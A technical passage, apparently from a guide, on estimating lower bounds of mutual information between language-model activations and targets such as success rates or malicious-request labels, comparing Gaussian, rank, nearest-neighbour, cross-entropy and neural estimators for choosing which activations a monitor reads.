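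This is the two-cluster problem of Foster and Grassberger, with the large cluster spread out and the rare one far away. Massive activations create the rare cluster in every text. The target's outlier doesn't have to be large. If the target rises by 10 on first tokens instead of 100, the correlation is still 0.30 and the formula gives 0.05 nats, six times the maximum possible mutual information.

A Gaussian target rules out this error, whatever the activations look like.

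### A good candidate at the bottom

The opposite error can happen even with a Gaussian target. If the target is standard normal and the signal equals the target plus independent normal noise with variance 0.25, the squared correlation is 1/1.25 = 0.8 and the mutual information is 0.80 nats. Now suppose we add 1,000 to the signal on a random 0.1% of tokens.

The information hardly changes, since anyone can recognise the shifted values and subtract 1,000. But the signal's variance rises from 1.25 to 1,000. The covariance with the target remains 1, so the correlation falls from 0.89 to 0.03 and the formula gives 0.0005 nats. That is a valid lower bound but useless for ranking. In a sample of 1,600 examples, about a fifth of irrelevant neurons, or more than 90,000 of the 459,000 neurons in the running example, would have a correlation above 0.03 by chance.

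The score also depends heavily on which examples are sampled. One in five samples of 1,600 examples would contain none of the shifted values, and the candidate's correlation would then be about 0.89.

How much an outlier lowers the score depends on its size and its frequency. If a share ε of examples is shifted by a standard deviations of the ordinary values, independently of the target, the squared correlation is divided by approximately

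1 + εa².

At ε = 0.001, outliers of 10 standard deviations reduce the squared correlation by only 9%. At 32 standard deviations they halve it, and at 100 they divide it by 11.

The score therefore depends on where the builder reads the activations. Most current models normalise a layer's vector before the next block uses it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues prove that no normalised value can exceed the square root of the number of channels, which is 64 for a vector of 4,096 numbers. If ordinary normalised values have a standard deviation of 1 and the outliers are at this maximum, the formula gives 0.09 nats in the example instead of 0.0005.

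A whole layer is less vulnerable than a single channel because the fitted weights can avoid the channels with outliers. However, the usual preparation steps can interfere:

- Scaling every activation to variance 1 before a ridge regression would divide the ordinary values in the example by 32. To use them, the regression needs a weight 32 times as large, which the penalty discourages.
- If one token in 1,000 has the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B, the first principal component accounts for roughly nine tenths of the layer's variance and mainly indicates which tokens those are.

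### Heavy tails and sampling error

Heavy tails make the correlation harder to estimate, even when the population correlation is a good guide. This effect has a simple form for elliptical distributions, whose contours of equal density are ellipses. As in the Student-t pair, let x = Rz₁ and y = Rz₂, where (z₁, z₂) is jointly Gaussian and R is an independent random factor, scaled so that E[R²] = 1 and x and y have variance 1.

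1. In a large sample, the error of the sample correlation is approximately the average of xy − ½ρ(x² + y²) over the n examples. Its variance is therefore E[(xy − ½ρ(x² + y²))²] / n.
2. For the Gaussian pair, this variance equals (1 − ρ²)² / n.
3. Replacing z₁ and z₂ by x and y multiplies the expression in brackets by R², so the variance grows by a factor of E[R⁴].
4. The fourth moment of x is 3E[R⁴], so its excess kurtosis is 3(E[R⁴] − 1). With κ for one third of the excess kurtosis, E[R⁴] = 1 + κ.

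The variance of the sample correlation is therefore 1 + κ times its Gaussian value, whatever ρ is. An excess kurtosis of 3 doubles the variance, and an excess kurtosis of 6, that of a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, triples it. An excess kurtosis of 297 multiplies it by 100, so 10,000 examples give only the precision of 100 Gaussian ones. The best of 459,000 uncorrelated candidates could then reach a sample correlation of roughly 0.5, compared with 0.05 for Gaussian data. With 4 or fewer degrees of freedom, the Student-t distribution has infinite kurtosis, and the error shrinks more slowly than 1/√n.

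The factor is large because signal and target are extreme on the same examples. If the two are independent, the factor equals 1 for any kurtosis, as long as the variances are finite. Shuffling separates the extreme activations from the extreme targets, so a permutation test doesn't reproduce the inflation.

A bounded target also limits how much heavy-tailed activations can distort the score. For an uncorrelated candidate, the factor is the average of x²y² for standardised x and y, so it can't exceed the largest possible y². That limit is 2.5 for a success rate with eleven equally common values and 999 for a label with 0.1% positives. For a balanced yes-or-no label, y² is always 1, so the kurtosis of the activations has no effect. Heavy-tailed activations can therefore distort the score most when positive labels are rare or the target is also heavy-tailed.

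### Checking a candidate

The builder can check the leading candidates with little extra computation. The next table shows the expected results for a jointly Gaussian pair and for the two examples with outliers.

| Check | Jointly Gaussian, ρ = 0.89 | Useless candidate | Good candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis of the signal | 0 | 993 | 993 |
| Share of variance from the top 0.1% | 1.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
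| Share of covariance from the top 0.1% | 1.3% | 99.9% | about 0.1% |
| Correlation, all tokens | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Correlation, outlier tokens removed | 0.89 | 0 | 0.89 |

**Kurtosis of the projected signal.** For a layer, what matters is the kurtosis of the weighted sum aᵀx on held-out data, because a sum of many activations can be close to Gaussian even if some of them are not. With 400 Gaussian examples, the sample excess kurtosis has a standard error of about 0.25. In a sample of n examples, it can't exceed roughly n − 5, so a value of 390 from 400 problems means that a single problem accounts for nearly all the variance, and the true kurtosis could be far higher.

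High kurtosis is a reason to examine a candidate further, but not a reason to reject it. The useless candidate and the good one in the table have the same kurtosis, and a sparse feature with a kurtosis of 95 can have a reasonable score.

**Share of covariance.** Each example contributes (uᵢ − ū)(vᵢ − v̄) to the covariance, where u is the projected signal and v the projected target. The builder sorts the contributions by absolute size, adds up the top 0.1% and divides by the total. For jointly Gaussian data with a correlation between 0.5 and 0.9, this share is 1% to 2%. A share near 100% means the score depends mostly on a handful of examples. With fewer than a few thousand examples, the top 0.1% is too small a group, so it is better to look at the three largest contributions.

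This check can't detect a good candidate that outliers have hidden. The outliers are unrelated to the target, so their contributions tend to cancel. But they inflate the signal's variance, which the same calculation with (uᵢ − ū)² reveals. Because such a candidate has a low score, the builder must run the variance check on all candidates, not only the leading ones.

**Recomputation without outlier tokens.** The builder removes the first token of each text, any special beginning-of-text token, and the first full stop and newline. The builder should also remove any other tokens with massive activations, whatever the words. The builder then refits the weights and compares the scores. The useless candidate's correlation falls from 0.95 to zero, and the good one's rises from 0.03 to 0.89.

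The new score applies only to the remaining tokens, but it also gives a bound for all of them. Let G indicate whether a token was removed. If G can be read from the activation itself, as it can for a massive activation, the chain rule gives

I(X;Y) = I(G;Y) + I(X;Y|G) ≥ P(G = 0) · I(X;Y|G = 0).

Multiplying a valid lower bound for the remaining tokens by their share of the sample therefore gives a valid lower bound for the full sample. For the good candidate, this is 0.999 × 0.80, or about 0.80 nats. The formula is valid for the remaining tokens only if the target is Gaussian among them.

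Reading the most extreme examples before removing anything helps the builder distinguish massive activations from the peaks of a sparse neuron. Massive activations have nearly the same value on the same kinds of token in every text, whereas a sparse neuron's peaks depend on the content. Removing those peaks would discard information, so clipping the values or replacing them with their ranks is often safer.

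A bootstrap interval can hide a dependence on one example, so it helps to plot the individual bootstrap results. Suppose a sample of 1,600 contains one outlier like those of the useless candidate. The sample correlation is then about 0.93. About 37% of resamples omit the outlier and give a correlation near zero, while nearly all the others give more than 0.9. Two separate peaks in the plot mean that the score depends on whether one example is present.

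## Scores that remain valid without Gaussian data

Transforming the variables before computing the correlation can avoid the errors of the Gaussian formula, as can using a score that assumes nothing about their distribution. The fastest of these methods sorts the target values once, while the slowest train a neural network for every candidate. For a scalar target, the faster methods are usually enough for a first ranking.

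### Making the target Gaussian

The formula needs only a Gaussian target, and the rank-to-Gaussian transform makes any continuous scalar target Gaussian:

1. Rank the n target values from 1 to n.
2. Replace the value with rank r by Φ⁻¹((r − ½)/n), the normal quantile of its rank.
3. Refit the weights on the new target, compute the held-out correlation and put it into the formula.

The transform applies only to the target and is invertible, so it preserves the target's mutual information with the activations. In a sample of 1,600, it maps the largest target value to 3.42, however extreme that value was.

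In the earlier example, where a useless candidate is extreme on the same tokens as the target, the transform lowers the score from 1.19 to 0.0057 nats, below the ceiling of 0.008 nats. The target's average value on first tokens falls from about 100 to 3.37, which reduces the correlation from 0.95 to 0.11. The transform can also raise a score that was too low. If the target is the cube of one variable in a jointly Gaussian pair with correlation 0.9, the transform undoes the cubing and raises the score from 0.33 to the full 0.83 nats.

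Foster and Grassberger separate tied values by adding small random numbers, which is valid for the same reason as the randomised label. For a success rate with eleven values, the constant c handles ties without random numbers. If the target has several components, the builder should fit the weights b first and then transform the projected target bᵀY.

Transforming the target does not help a good candidate whose own outliers lower its score, and it can make a linear relation nonlinear. Suppose the target is the exponential of a normal variable and the signal is an exact copy of the target. The transform reduces their correlation from 1 to 0.76, so the formula gives 0.44 nats although the true information is infinite. Transforming the signal too solves both problems. Transforming the target is still the better first step, because it makes the score valid and takes only one sort for all 459,000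 neurons.

### Clipping or ranking the signal

The data-processing inequality allows the builder to apply any function f to the signal. If the target is Gaussian,

I(X;Y) ≥ I(f(X);Y) ≥ −½ log(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is now the correlation between f(X) and Y. A poor choice of f loosens the bound but can't invalidate it.

Clipping replaces every value beyond a limit with that limit. In the example of a good candidate with rare shifts of 1,000, clipping at ±5 raises the score from 0.0005 to 0.765 nats, where the true value is 0.80. The shifted values are still wrong, but they now add only 0.025 to a variance of 1.25. Clipping at three standard deviations of the ordinary values would give 0.78 nats, as would the rank-to-Gaussian transform, which doesn't require choosing a limit.

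The clipping limits should come from the fitting folds, using the same rule for all candidates. A common rule sets them at a multiple of the median absolute deviation, but this is zero for a neuron that outputs zero on most prompts, so clipping would set all its outputs to zero. A high percentile of the neuron's nonzero values is a safer limit. For a layer, it helps to clip each activation before fitting the weights, so that massive activations don't dominate the fit, and then to clip the projected signal.

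Clipping loses information when the size of the extreme values matters, as it might for a neuron that responds weakly to many requests and very strongly to malicious ones. The builder can compute the score with and without clipping and keep the better version, as long as they don't use the final test problems to choose.

The target needs to be transformed even if the signal is clipped. With the original target, the useless candidate would still score 0.011 nats after clipping, which is above its ceiling.

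### Ranks on both sides

Combining the two repairs gives a score that depends only on ranks. Ince, Giordano and colleagues proposed this score, called Gaussian-copula mutual information, for brain imaging in 2017. A copula is the joint distribution of two variables' ranks, which describes their dependence separately from their individual distributions. The method projects the signal and the target to one scalar each, applies the rank-to-Gaussian transform to both, and puts their correlation into the formula.

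The bound is valid as long as the target is Gaussian, so ranking the signal as well mainly reduces sampling error. If both variables are Gaussian, extreme values can at most triple the variance of an uncorrelated candidate's sample correlation, whereas they multiplied it by 100 in the earlier heavy-tailed example.

The projection has to come before the ranking because making each component Gaussian is not enough, as the earlier counterexample with four standard normal variables showed.

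#### A bound from Spearman's correlation

Foster and Grassberger prefer to leave the ranks uniform. They rescale them to run from −1 to 1, which makes their ordinary correlation equal to Spearman's correlation S, and look for the smallest mutual information that two uniform variables with this correlation can have. The minimum has the density

p(x,y) = f(x) f(y) exp(−λ(x − y)²),

where λ sets the strength of the dependence. For a given λ, they start with a constant f and adjust it repeatedly until both variables are uniform. They then compute S and the information from the result. Repeating this for many values of λ gives a table, part of which appears here in nats, next to what the Gaussian formula would give for the same S:

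| Spearman's S | Valid lower bound | Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.519 | 0.152 | 0.157 |
| 0.718 | 0.340 | 0.362 |
| 0.901 | 0.764 | 0.833 |
| 0.972 | 1.336 | 1.450 |

Putting S straight into the Gaussian formula would therefore overstate the guaranteed information by 3% to 9%. Except when S is close to ±1, the bound is approximately

−½ (1 − 0.122 S² + 0.053 S¹²) log(1 − S²).

For a jointly Gaussian pair, the Spearman bound is looser than the version with Gaussian ranks. At a correlation of 0.6 it gives 0.20 nats instead of 0.22, and at 0.9 it gives 0.73 instead of 0.83. Extreme ranks affect it less, though, because the highest rank is 1.7 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 3.4 for Gaussian ranks in a sample of 1,600.

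The next table applies the repairs to the two examples with outliers.

| Score, in nats | Useless candidate | Good candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian formula, no transform | 1.19 | 0.0005 |
| Gaussian target | 0.0057 | 0.0005 |
| Clipped signal | 0.011 | 0.765 |
| Gaussian target and clipped signal | below 0.001 | 0.765 |
| Gaussian ranks on both sides | below 0.001 | 0.78 |
| Spearman bound | below 0.001 | 0.70 |
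| True information | at most 0.008 | about 0.80 |

Replacing both variables with their ranks is a good default for comparing single neurons, because it needs no tuning and puts all candidates on the same scale. This method can't detect a relation that rises and falls symmetrically, such as the one between a normal variable and its square.

Painsky and Tishby describe a way to check how much a better transformation could recover. They use Breiman and Friedman's alternating conditional expectation algorithm, which starts with some transformation of the target. The algorithm replaces the signal with its best prediction of the transformed target, then replaces the target with its best prediction from the new signal, and repeats until it converges to the maximal correlation. Putting that correlation into the Gaussian formula gives a ceiling for all scores of this kind, but not a lower bound on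 the information. If the ceiling is low and a direct estimate of the information is high, the builder needs a different method.

### Nearest neighbours on the projected pair

The nearest-neighbour estimator of Kraskov and colleagues, which Lin and colleagues used for their sensors, can detect dependence of any shape between the two projected scalars. It suits a shortlist of perhaps a few hundred candidates whose relation to the target may be curved. It estimates all the information a single neuron carries about the target, because no projection is needed, but for a layer it estimates only the information kept by a projection chosen for its correlation.

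Large tests support using the nearest-neighbour estimator on scalars. *Beyond Normal* (Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues, 2023) compared nine estimators on 40 tasks with known mutual information, using ten samples of 10,000 points for each task. Most tasks with one variable on each side were manageable. When the variables were vectors and only two pairs of components interacted, the nearest-neighbour estimate fell to about 70% of the true value with five components per side, and to 10% with 25. Applying the estimator directly to a whole layer would therefore probably miss most of the information.

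Heavy tails made mutual information harder to estimate. Czyż and colleagues lengthened the tails of Gaussian data by raising each component to a power while keeping its sign. Estimates got worse as the power increased, although the true mutual information stayed the same. Replacing each component's values with their ranks would completely undo this change. They also tested multivariate Student-t data in which all correlations are zero and the only dependence comes from a random factor shared by the components. With few degrees of freedom, nearest-neighbour and neural estimators gave values far below the true one, while the estimates based on canonical correlations varied widely between samples. Shortening the tails with the inverse hyperbolic sine function helped, but the results remained much worse than for Gaussian data with similar dimension and mutual information.

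They call accurate estimation for long-tailed data an open problem. The shared factor contributes less mutual information between two scalars than between two vectors. With 3 degrees of freedom, it contributes 0.04 nats for scalars and 0.30 nats for vectors of five components each. If a builder suspects such a dependence, the length of the activation vector is a natural candidate to add.

The best number of neighbours, k, depends on how large the mutual information is. For candidates with 0.1 nats, random scatter is the larger problem, and a higher k reduces it. Foster and Grassberger used k = 40 for their 336 measurements per gene. In the benchmark by Foresti and colleagues, k = 1 gave this estimator its smallest average error, which on Gaussian data was 1.80 nats, compared with 2.85 for k = 20. But those averages include several dimensions and true values of up to 10 nats, where the estimator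 is far too low and a small k reduces the bias.

### Cross-entropy for labels

If the target is a yes-or-no label, the best option is usually to train a probe that outputs probabilities. Let q(y|x) be the probability that the probe assigns to label y given activations x. Its cross-entropy is the average of −log q(y|x) over the examples, and

I(X;Y) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy.

The probe's cross-entropy equals the conditional entropy H(Y|X) plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true label probabilities and the probe's. This divergence can't be negative, so the cross-entropy is at least H(Y|X). This inequality, known as the Barber–Agakov bound, holds for any distribution of the activations.

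In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) applied this method to a robot arm that holds a pan of wax over a hotplate. The label was whether the wax had overheated, and the candidate signals were a neural network's encodings of colour and infrared camera images. They took recordings that were not used to train the encoder and used 80% to fit a linear probe, 10% to calibrate it and 10% to compute the cross-entropy. They calibrated the probe by dividing its log-odds by a constant, which corrects overconfident or underconfident probabilities without changing their order.

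The colour camera provided 22% of the label's entropy and the infrared camera 80%, while their accuracies were much closer, at 87% and 97%. The information score fitted the robot's behaviour better than accuracy did. In 20 trials, a safety controller with only the colour camera failed to lift the pan in time 85% of the time, while a controller with both cameras always succeeded. The exact entropy shares are uncertain because Kim and colleagues had only 40 recordings for this task, which leaves about four for the final evaluation.

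For the Gaussian classes considered earlier, an ideal logistic probe recovers all the information. With balanced classes at distance D = 2, it recovers 0.337 nats, while the randomised-label correction guarantees at most 0.216. With 1% positives and D = 4, the probe recovers 0.048 nats and the correction guarantees at most 0.029. If the classes differ only in variance, a linear probe recovers no information, but adding the squared activation as an input recovers the full 0.19 nats.

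Fitting and testing the probe need some care:

- One confident mistake can cancel the whole score. If a probe gives the true label a probability of 0.001 on one example in 100, that mistake alone adds 0.069 nats to the cross-entropy, more than the entire entropy of a label with 1% positives. A negative score counts as zero.
- A probe trained on equal numbers of malicious and harmless requests overestimates the probability of a malicious one. If 1% are malicious in use, the builder should subtract log 99, or 4.6, from its log-odds and weight the test examples accordingly.
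- A test set of 400 requests with 1% positives contains about four malicious ones, which is too few for a reliable score.

The cross-entropy bound also works for other targets. A probe with eleven outputs can predict the success rate. Even a linear one can detect the neuron that is strongly active on both the easiest and the hardest problems, because the probe can raise the probabilities of both extremes at once. For a Gaussian target, a probe that predicts a normal distribution with a linear mean and constant variance gives exactly −½ log(1 − ρ²), so the Gaussian formula is a special case of the cross-entropy bound.

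### Choosing projections by information

All the scores for layers so far use weights that maximise correlation or minimise a prediction error. Tsur, Goldfeld and Greenewald, in *Max-Sliced Mutual Information*, propose to choose the projections that maximise the mutual information itself:

max over A, B of I(AᵀX; BᵀY),

where A and B project each side onto k dimensions. The result never exceeds I(X;Y), and it is zero only if X and Y are independent. For jointly Gaussian data, the best projections are the canonical ones and the value equals the canonical correlation formula with its first k terms.

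To estimate it, Tsur and colleagues train the projections together with a neural network T that scores pairs of projected values. The training maximises

E[T(u,v)] − log E[exp T(u′,v′)],

where (u,v) are real pairs and (u′,v′) are pairs with the targets shuffled. For any function T, this expression is at most the mutual information. The estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, whatever the number of activations, if the network grows with the sample. The constants can still be large, and a search over 4,096 weights can overfit here as it does in a regression, so the builder needs held-out data.

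Max-slicing can find dependence that canonical correlation misses, but a single projection may capture only a small part of the mutual information. In the example of twenty neurons that differ only in variance between harmless and malicious requests, no single projection gives more than 0.19 nats, while the twenty neurons together carry at least 0.67 nats.

An older variant averages the information over random projections instead of searching for the best one. *Curse of Slicing* (Semenenko, Butakov and colleagues, 2025) shows that this average is misleading. If each of the d components of one Gaussian vector correlates with its counterpart in another, the total information grows without limit as d increases, but the average falls to zero. Even when one vector completely determines the other, the average can't exceed 3/(d − 1), which is 0.0007 nats for 4,096 components. Replacing all components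 with copies of the first loses information but raises the average, because every random projection then picks up the same variable.

Simulations with four distributions showed the same pattern. They used 10,000 samples, 128 random projections and the nearest-neighbour estimator with k = 1. As the dependence grew, the average levelled off early, at a value that fell roughly as 1/d. Ranking by this score would favour layers that repeat the same information in many activations.

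Semenenko and colleagues also criticise max-slicing because it ignores all but the strongest k relations, and because its value can fall when the same dependence spreads over more components. This objection matters for targets with many components, but a scalar target with Gaussian data has only one canonical correlation, so max-slicing ignores no relations.

### Neural estimators and normalising flows

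Neural estimators train a network on the full vectors instead of projecting them first. Abdelaleem and colleagues tested them on pairs of 500-dimensional vectors that nonlinear networks had generated from ten underlying variables, with a true mutual information of 2.77 nats. The neural estimates came close to this value. The canonical correlation formula failed on the same data, because each added canonical pair fitted another piece of the nonlinear relation and raised the formula's value, with no obvious limit.

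The estimators did worse with more underlying variables. With 100 instead of ten, their estimates stayed well below the true value even with about 100,000 samples, and with 500 they recovered almost none of the mutual information. The estimators can also be inaccurate when the true mutual information is high. InfoNCE, a common type, can't exceed the logarithm of the number of examples it compares at once, which was 4.85 nats for batches of 128. Another, SMILE, greatly overestimated a true value of 5.55 nats when it had many samples. The success rate in the running example has at most 2.40 nats of entropy, so neither problem is likely to affect it.

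On pairs of noisy handwritten digits that shared only the digit shown, the full procedure gave 2.17 ± 0.08 nats from 16,384 pairs, close to the true value of 2.30. However, the procedure isn't practical for 459,000 neurons.

Foresti and colleagues found little reason to use such networks on low-dimensional data, where nearest-neighbour estimators were more accurate and needed less computation. Estimators that learn to separate real from shuffled pairs remained accurate with only 500 samples when the mutual information was low. Generative estimators, which model the data distribution, performed better with high dimensions and high mutual information but tended to overestimate when there were few samples.

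A normalising flow is an invertible neural network trained to make data Gaussian. In *How Vision Becomes Language*, Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) used one on LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. They averaged the activations over tokens, kept enough principal components to cover 95% of the variance, applied the flow and then used Gaussian formulas. The target was a single number, the model's score for the correct answer.

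In the last layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the estimated total information was between 9 and 22 nats, depending on the task. Under the Gaussian formula, even 9.4 nats would mean the activations leave less than a hundred-millionth of the target's variance unexplained. Overfitting or a nearly singular covariance matrix is a more likely explanation for such high values. Wu and colleagues advise caution with the absolute values and rely on the pattern across layers, which was very similar in two versions of the model.

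The flow is invertible, so it preserves information, but the next step requires a Gaussian variable and a trained flow only approximates one. Ranking makes a scalar target Gaussian without any training, so a flow is worth considering mainly for targets with many components.

### When an estimate exceeds the bound

The inequalities in this section apply to true correlations and averages. A builder can only estimate these, so the resulting score can exceed the true mutual information by chance even when the inequality is valid. If a candidate carries no information, its correlation on 400 held-out problems is still rarely exactly zero, and squaring it gives a small positive score.

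The risk grows as the correlation ρ approaches 1. Foresti and colleagues point out that a small error in ρ changes the formula's value by about ρ/(1 − ρ²) times that error. This multiplier is 0.9 at ρ = 0.6, 4.7 at 0.9 and 50 at 0.99. At ρ = 1 − 10⁻⁶, roughly the limit of single-precision arithmetic, the formula gives 6.56 nats, so higher values are mostly numerical noise.

For correlation scores, the builder can put the lower end of the bootstrap interval into the formula. The cross-entropy score is the average of log[q(y|x)/p(y)] over the test examples, where p(y) is the overall share of label y. Because this score is an average, an ordinary standard error applies if the examples are independent and p(y) is known.

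The bootstrap doesn't work for nearest-neighbour estimators, because resampling creates exact copies of points, which are at distance zero from each other. Abdelaleem and colleagues use a different check that works with any estimator. They split the data into n equal parts, for each n from 1 to 10, and compute the estimate on each part. If the average estimate changes linearly with n, they extrapolate it to an infinite sample and take the error margin from the scatter between parts. If the trend is curved, they report that the estimation failed.

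For their neural estimators, they also use the held-out estimate to decide when to stop training, but report the value on the training data. They argue that this is more accurate, and in their tests the full procedure never gave a value significantly above the true mutual information. The reported value is still only an estimate, so a builder who needs a guaranteed lower bound should use the held-out value.

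Rank bounds can also be used to check estimators of mutual information. Foster and Grassberger argue that an estimator that falls below the Spearman bound should be as unacceptable as one that gives a negative value. In their gene data, most nearest-neighbour estimates satisfied the bound, and the violations occurred mainly where the correlation was small.

### Choosing a method

A reasonable order is to transform a continuous target to be Gaussian, rank or clip the signals, and score all candidates by correlation. For labels, the builder can use the corrected formula for the first pass and the cross-entropy bound for the leading candidates. The builder can then use nearest neighbours to look for curved relations among single neurons. It is best to keep the neural methods for a few important layers that simpler scores don't explain.

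| Method | Assumption | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian target | Continuous scalar target | One sort in total | Signals hidden by their own outliers; curved relations |
| Gaussian target, clipped signal | The same | One pass per candidate | Information in the size of extreme values |
| Gaussian ranks on both sides | Continuous scalar target after projection | One sort per candidate | Relations that rise and fall |
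| Spearman bound | Both projected scalars continuous | One sort per candidate | The same; slightly looser for Gaussian data |
| Nearest neighbours | Enough samples; few ties | Neighbour search per candidate | Anything the projection removes; no guarantee in one sample |
| Cross-entropy bound | Held-out labels with realistic shares | One probe per candidate | Patterns the probe can't represent |
| Max-sliced information | Dependence visible in k projections | One network per candidate | Information spread over more projections |
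| Neural estimators | Few underlying dimensions | Several networks per candidate | Many weak relations |
| Normalising flow and Gaussian formula | Flow output is truly Gaussian | One flow per candidate | Non-Gaussian dependence; errors near ρ = 1 |

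## From scores to a ranking and a set of monitors

The builder can use the scores to choose which activations the monitor should read. Sorting by ρ₁ finds the candidate that best predicts a scalar target linearly, which isn't always the one with the most information about the target. The top candidates may also duplicate each other, or score well for reasons that no longer hold once the monitor is in use.

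### What the order means

For a single scalar target, the Gaussian formula is an increasing function of ρ, so its errors don't change the ranking of activations. They do affect mutual information estimates in nats and comparisons between properties.

The candidate with the highest ρ also gives the linear monitor with the smallest squared error, because the best linear predictor leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of the target's variance unexplained. This holds for any distribution with finite variance.

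Ranking neurons by the lower bound can give a different order from ranking them by mutual information, because a larger lower bound doesn't imply a larger quantity. Suppose neuron A and a Gaussian target are jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.6, so the bound is exact and A carries 0.22 nats. Neuron B is the cube of a variable that is jointly Gaussian with the target and has a correlation of 0.75 with it. B's own correlation with the target is 0.58, which gives a lower bound of 0.21 nats, so B ranks below A. But cubing loses no information, so B carries 0.41 nats.

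Gaussian ranks would put these two neurons in the right order, but they don't help with every relation. To prove that one candidate carries more information than another, the builder needs a lower bound for the first that exceeds an upper bound for the second. For a discrete target, the only upper bound that is always available is the target's entropy, which for the success rate can be as high as 2.40 nats, far above any realistic score.

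### Targets with several components

With a vector target, ρ₁ can rank layers in the wrong order even when all the data are jointly Gaussian, because it ignores every canonical correlation after the largest. Suppose a target with three components has canonical correlations of 0.9, 0 and 0 with layer A, and 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 with layer B. Layer A ranks first by ρ₁, but its mutual information with the target is only 0.83 nats, compared with 1.53 for layer B.

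Recent papers combine all the correlations in different ways. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) measures how strongly pairs of attention heads vary together, and applies the Gaussian formula to every canonical correlation it retains. It correctly notes that, without joint Gaussianity, the result is only a covariance-based measure of dependence. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) also compares attention heads, but sums atanh(ρ), the inverse hyperbolic tangent of each correlation. A third option is to sum 1 − ρ², which gives the total variance that the best linear prediction leaves unexplained in the whitened target, so lower is better.

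The next table compares these scores for four layers.

| Layer | Canonical correlations | ρ₁ | Gaussian formula, all terms | Sum of atanh(ρ) | Sum of 1 − ρ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 1.47 | 2.19 |
| B | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.53 | 3.30 | 1.08 |
| C | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 1.65 | 2.25 |
| D | 0.999, 0, 0 | 0.999 | 3.11 | 3.80 | 2.00 |

No two of the scores put the four layers in the same order. The Gaussian formula gives a high score to a layer with a single near-perfect correlation, such as layer D, while the sum of 1 − ρ² ranks layers higher if they predict every component reasonably well. The atanh sum gives weak correlations more weight than the Gaussian formula does, because for small ρ, atanh(ρ) is close to ρ and the Gaussian formula is close to ρ²/2. The atanh sum is therefore more sensitive to the small correlations that appear by chance in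 any sample. *Looking Inside LLMs* acknowledges that its score also depends on how many correlations one keeps.

If the target's components matter separately, scoring them separately is safer. Suppose the target consists of the success rate and the length of the solution. A layer that predicts length very well but success hardly at all would have a high ρ₁, so a builder who wants to predict failures would choose the wrong layer.

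### Two studies that ranked layers

*Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher, 2025) speeds up models by replacing some attention layers with linear maps. To choose which layers to replace, it computes the canonical correlations ρ between each attention layer's input and output. It proves that if the output has no more dimensions than the input, the squared error of the best linear replacement, as a share of the output's variance, is at most the sum of 1 − ρ² over these correlations. It then ranks the layers by this bound and replaces those with the lowest values.

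In Mistral-7B, the average score on eight reasoning benchmarks fell from 70.2 to 70.0 with eight layers replaced, to 68.3 with twelve and to 58.8 with sixteen. A competing method that deletes attention layers scored 69.4, 66.5 and 52.9. These scores don't show which ranking is better, because one method replaced layers and the other deleted them.

Their bound needs no Gaussian assumption, since the error of a linear map depends only on covariances. But its size means little. If a layer had 4,096 canonical correlations of 0.99, the bound would be 82, although the share it bounds can't exceed 1. The ranking was still useful, which gives some support for ranking by a score even when its value isn't credible. However, the bound measures how linear a layer is, not what the layer reveals about a hidden property.

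The 2022 study by Xie and colleagues is closer to the builder's problem. Its canonical correlations with class labels predicted the performance of RoBERTa's layers almost perfectly. Using their own variability score, the researchers chose layers between 13 and 18 of 24, depending on the task. Fine-tuning around the chosen layer worked slightly better than fine-tuning around the middle layer on the two tasks where the layers were far enough apart to compare. A builder who reads a middle layer may therefore lose little performance.

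Xie and colleagues also found that their score barely changed between 40,000 and 5,000 examples but was unreliable with 200. After they fine-tuned the whole model on a task, the best layers were closer to the output, so a ranking can become outdated when the model changes.

### Choosing several signals

Neurons with high scores may carry the same information, so the top of the list is often not the best set of signals. Suppose two neurons are copies of each other and each has a correlation of 0.8 with a jointly Gaussian target. Together they carry 0.51 nats of information about the target, the same as either one alone.

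Replacing one copy with a neuron that has a correlation of only 0.6, but whose noise is independent of the other's, makes the pair more informative. When noise is independent, the signal-to-noise ratios ρ²/(1 − ρ²) add. Here they are 1.78 and 0.56, which sum to 2.34, so R² is 2.34/3.34 = 0.70 and the pair carries 0.60 nats.

For any two signals with correlations r₁ and r₂ with the target and r with each other,

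R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r r₁r₂) / (1 − r²).

If all candidates had independent noise, the ratios would add, and the k highest-scoring candidates would also be the best set of k. Overlap is a problem only when neurons share noise, which is likely within one network.

Greedy selection takes this overlap into account:

1. Choose the candidate with the highest ρ.
2. Regress every other candidate on the chosen ones and keep the residuals, the part that the chosen ones can't predict.
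3. Correlate each residual with the target. The square of this correlation is the R² that the candidate would add.
4. Add the candidate with the largest gain and return to step 2. Stop when R² on held-out problems no longer rises.

The held-out check matters because the best of many irrelevant neurons would still appear to raise R² a little in every round.

#### When greedy selection works

*Submodular meets Spectral* (Das and Kempe, 2011) analyses this procedure. Finding the best set of k variables is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The paper proves that greedy selection reaches at least a share 1 − e^(−γ) of the best possible R². Here γ, the submodularity ratio, is the worst-case ratio of the total gain from adding several variables separately to the gain from adding them together. If γ is at least 1, variables never add more together than the sum of their separate gains,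 and greedy selection reaches at least 63% of the best R². If the candidates are uncorrelated, greedy selection finds the best set, as Zocco, Maggipinto and colleagues (2021) point out in *Lazy FSCA for Unsupervised Variable Selection*.

The 63% guarantee fails when the candidates include suppressors, which are variables that make others more useful by removing their noise. Neuron B was a suppressor in the earlier example with four problems.

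*Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* (2016) shows how badly greedy selection can then fail. In a numerical version of its example, three candidates have correlations of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 with the target, and the builder wants two of them. Greedy selection takes the one with 0.2 and then the one with 0.1, for an R² of 0.05. But the candidate with zero correlation contains exactly the noise in the candidate with 0.1, so those two together predict the target perfectly (R² = 1).

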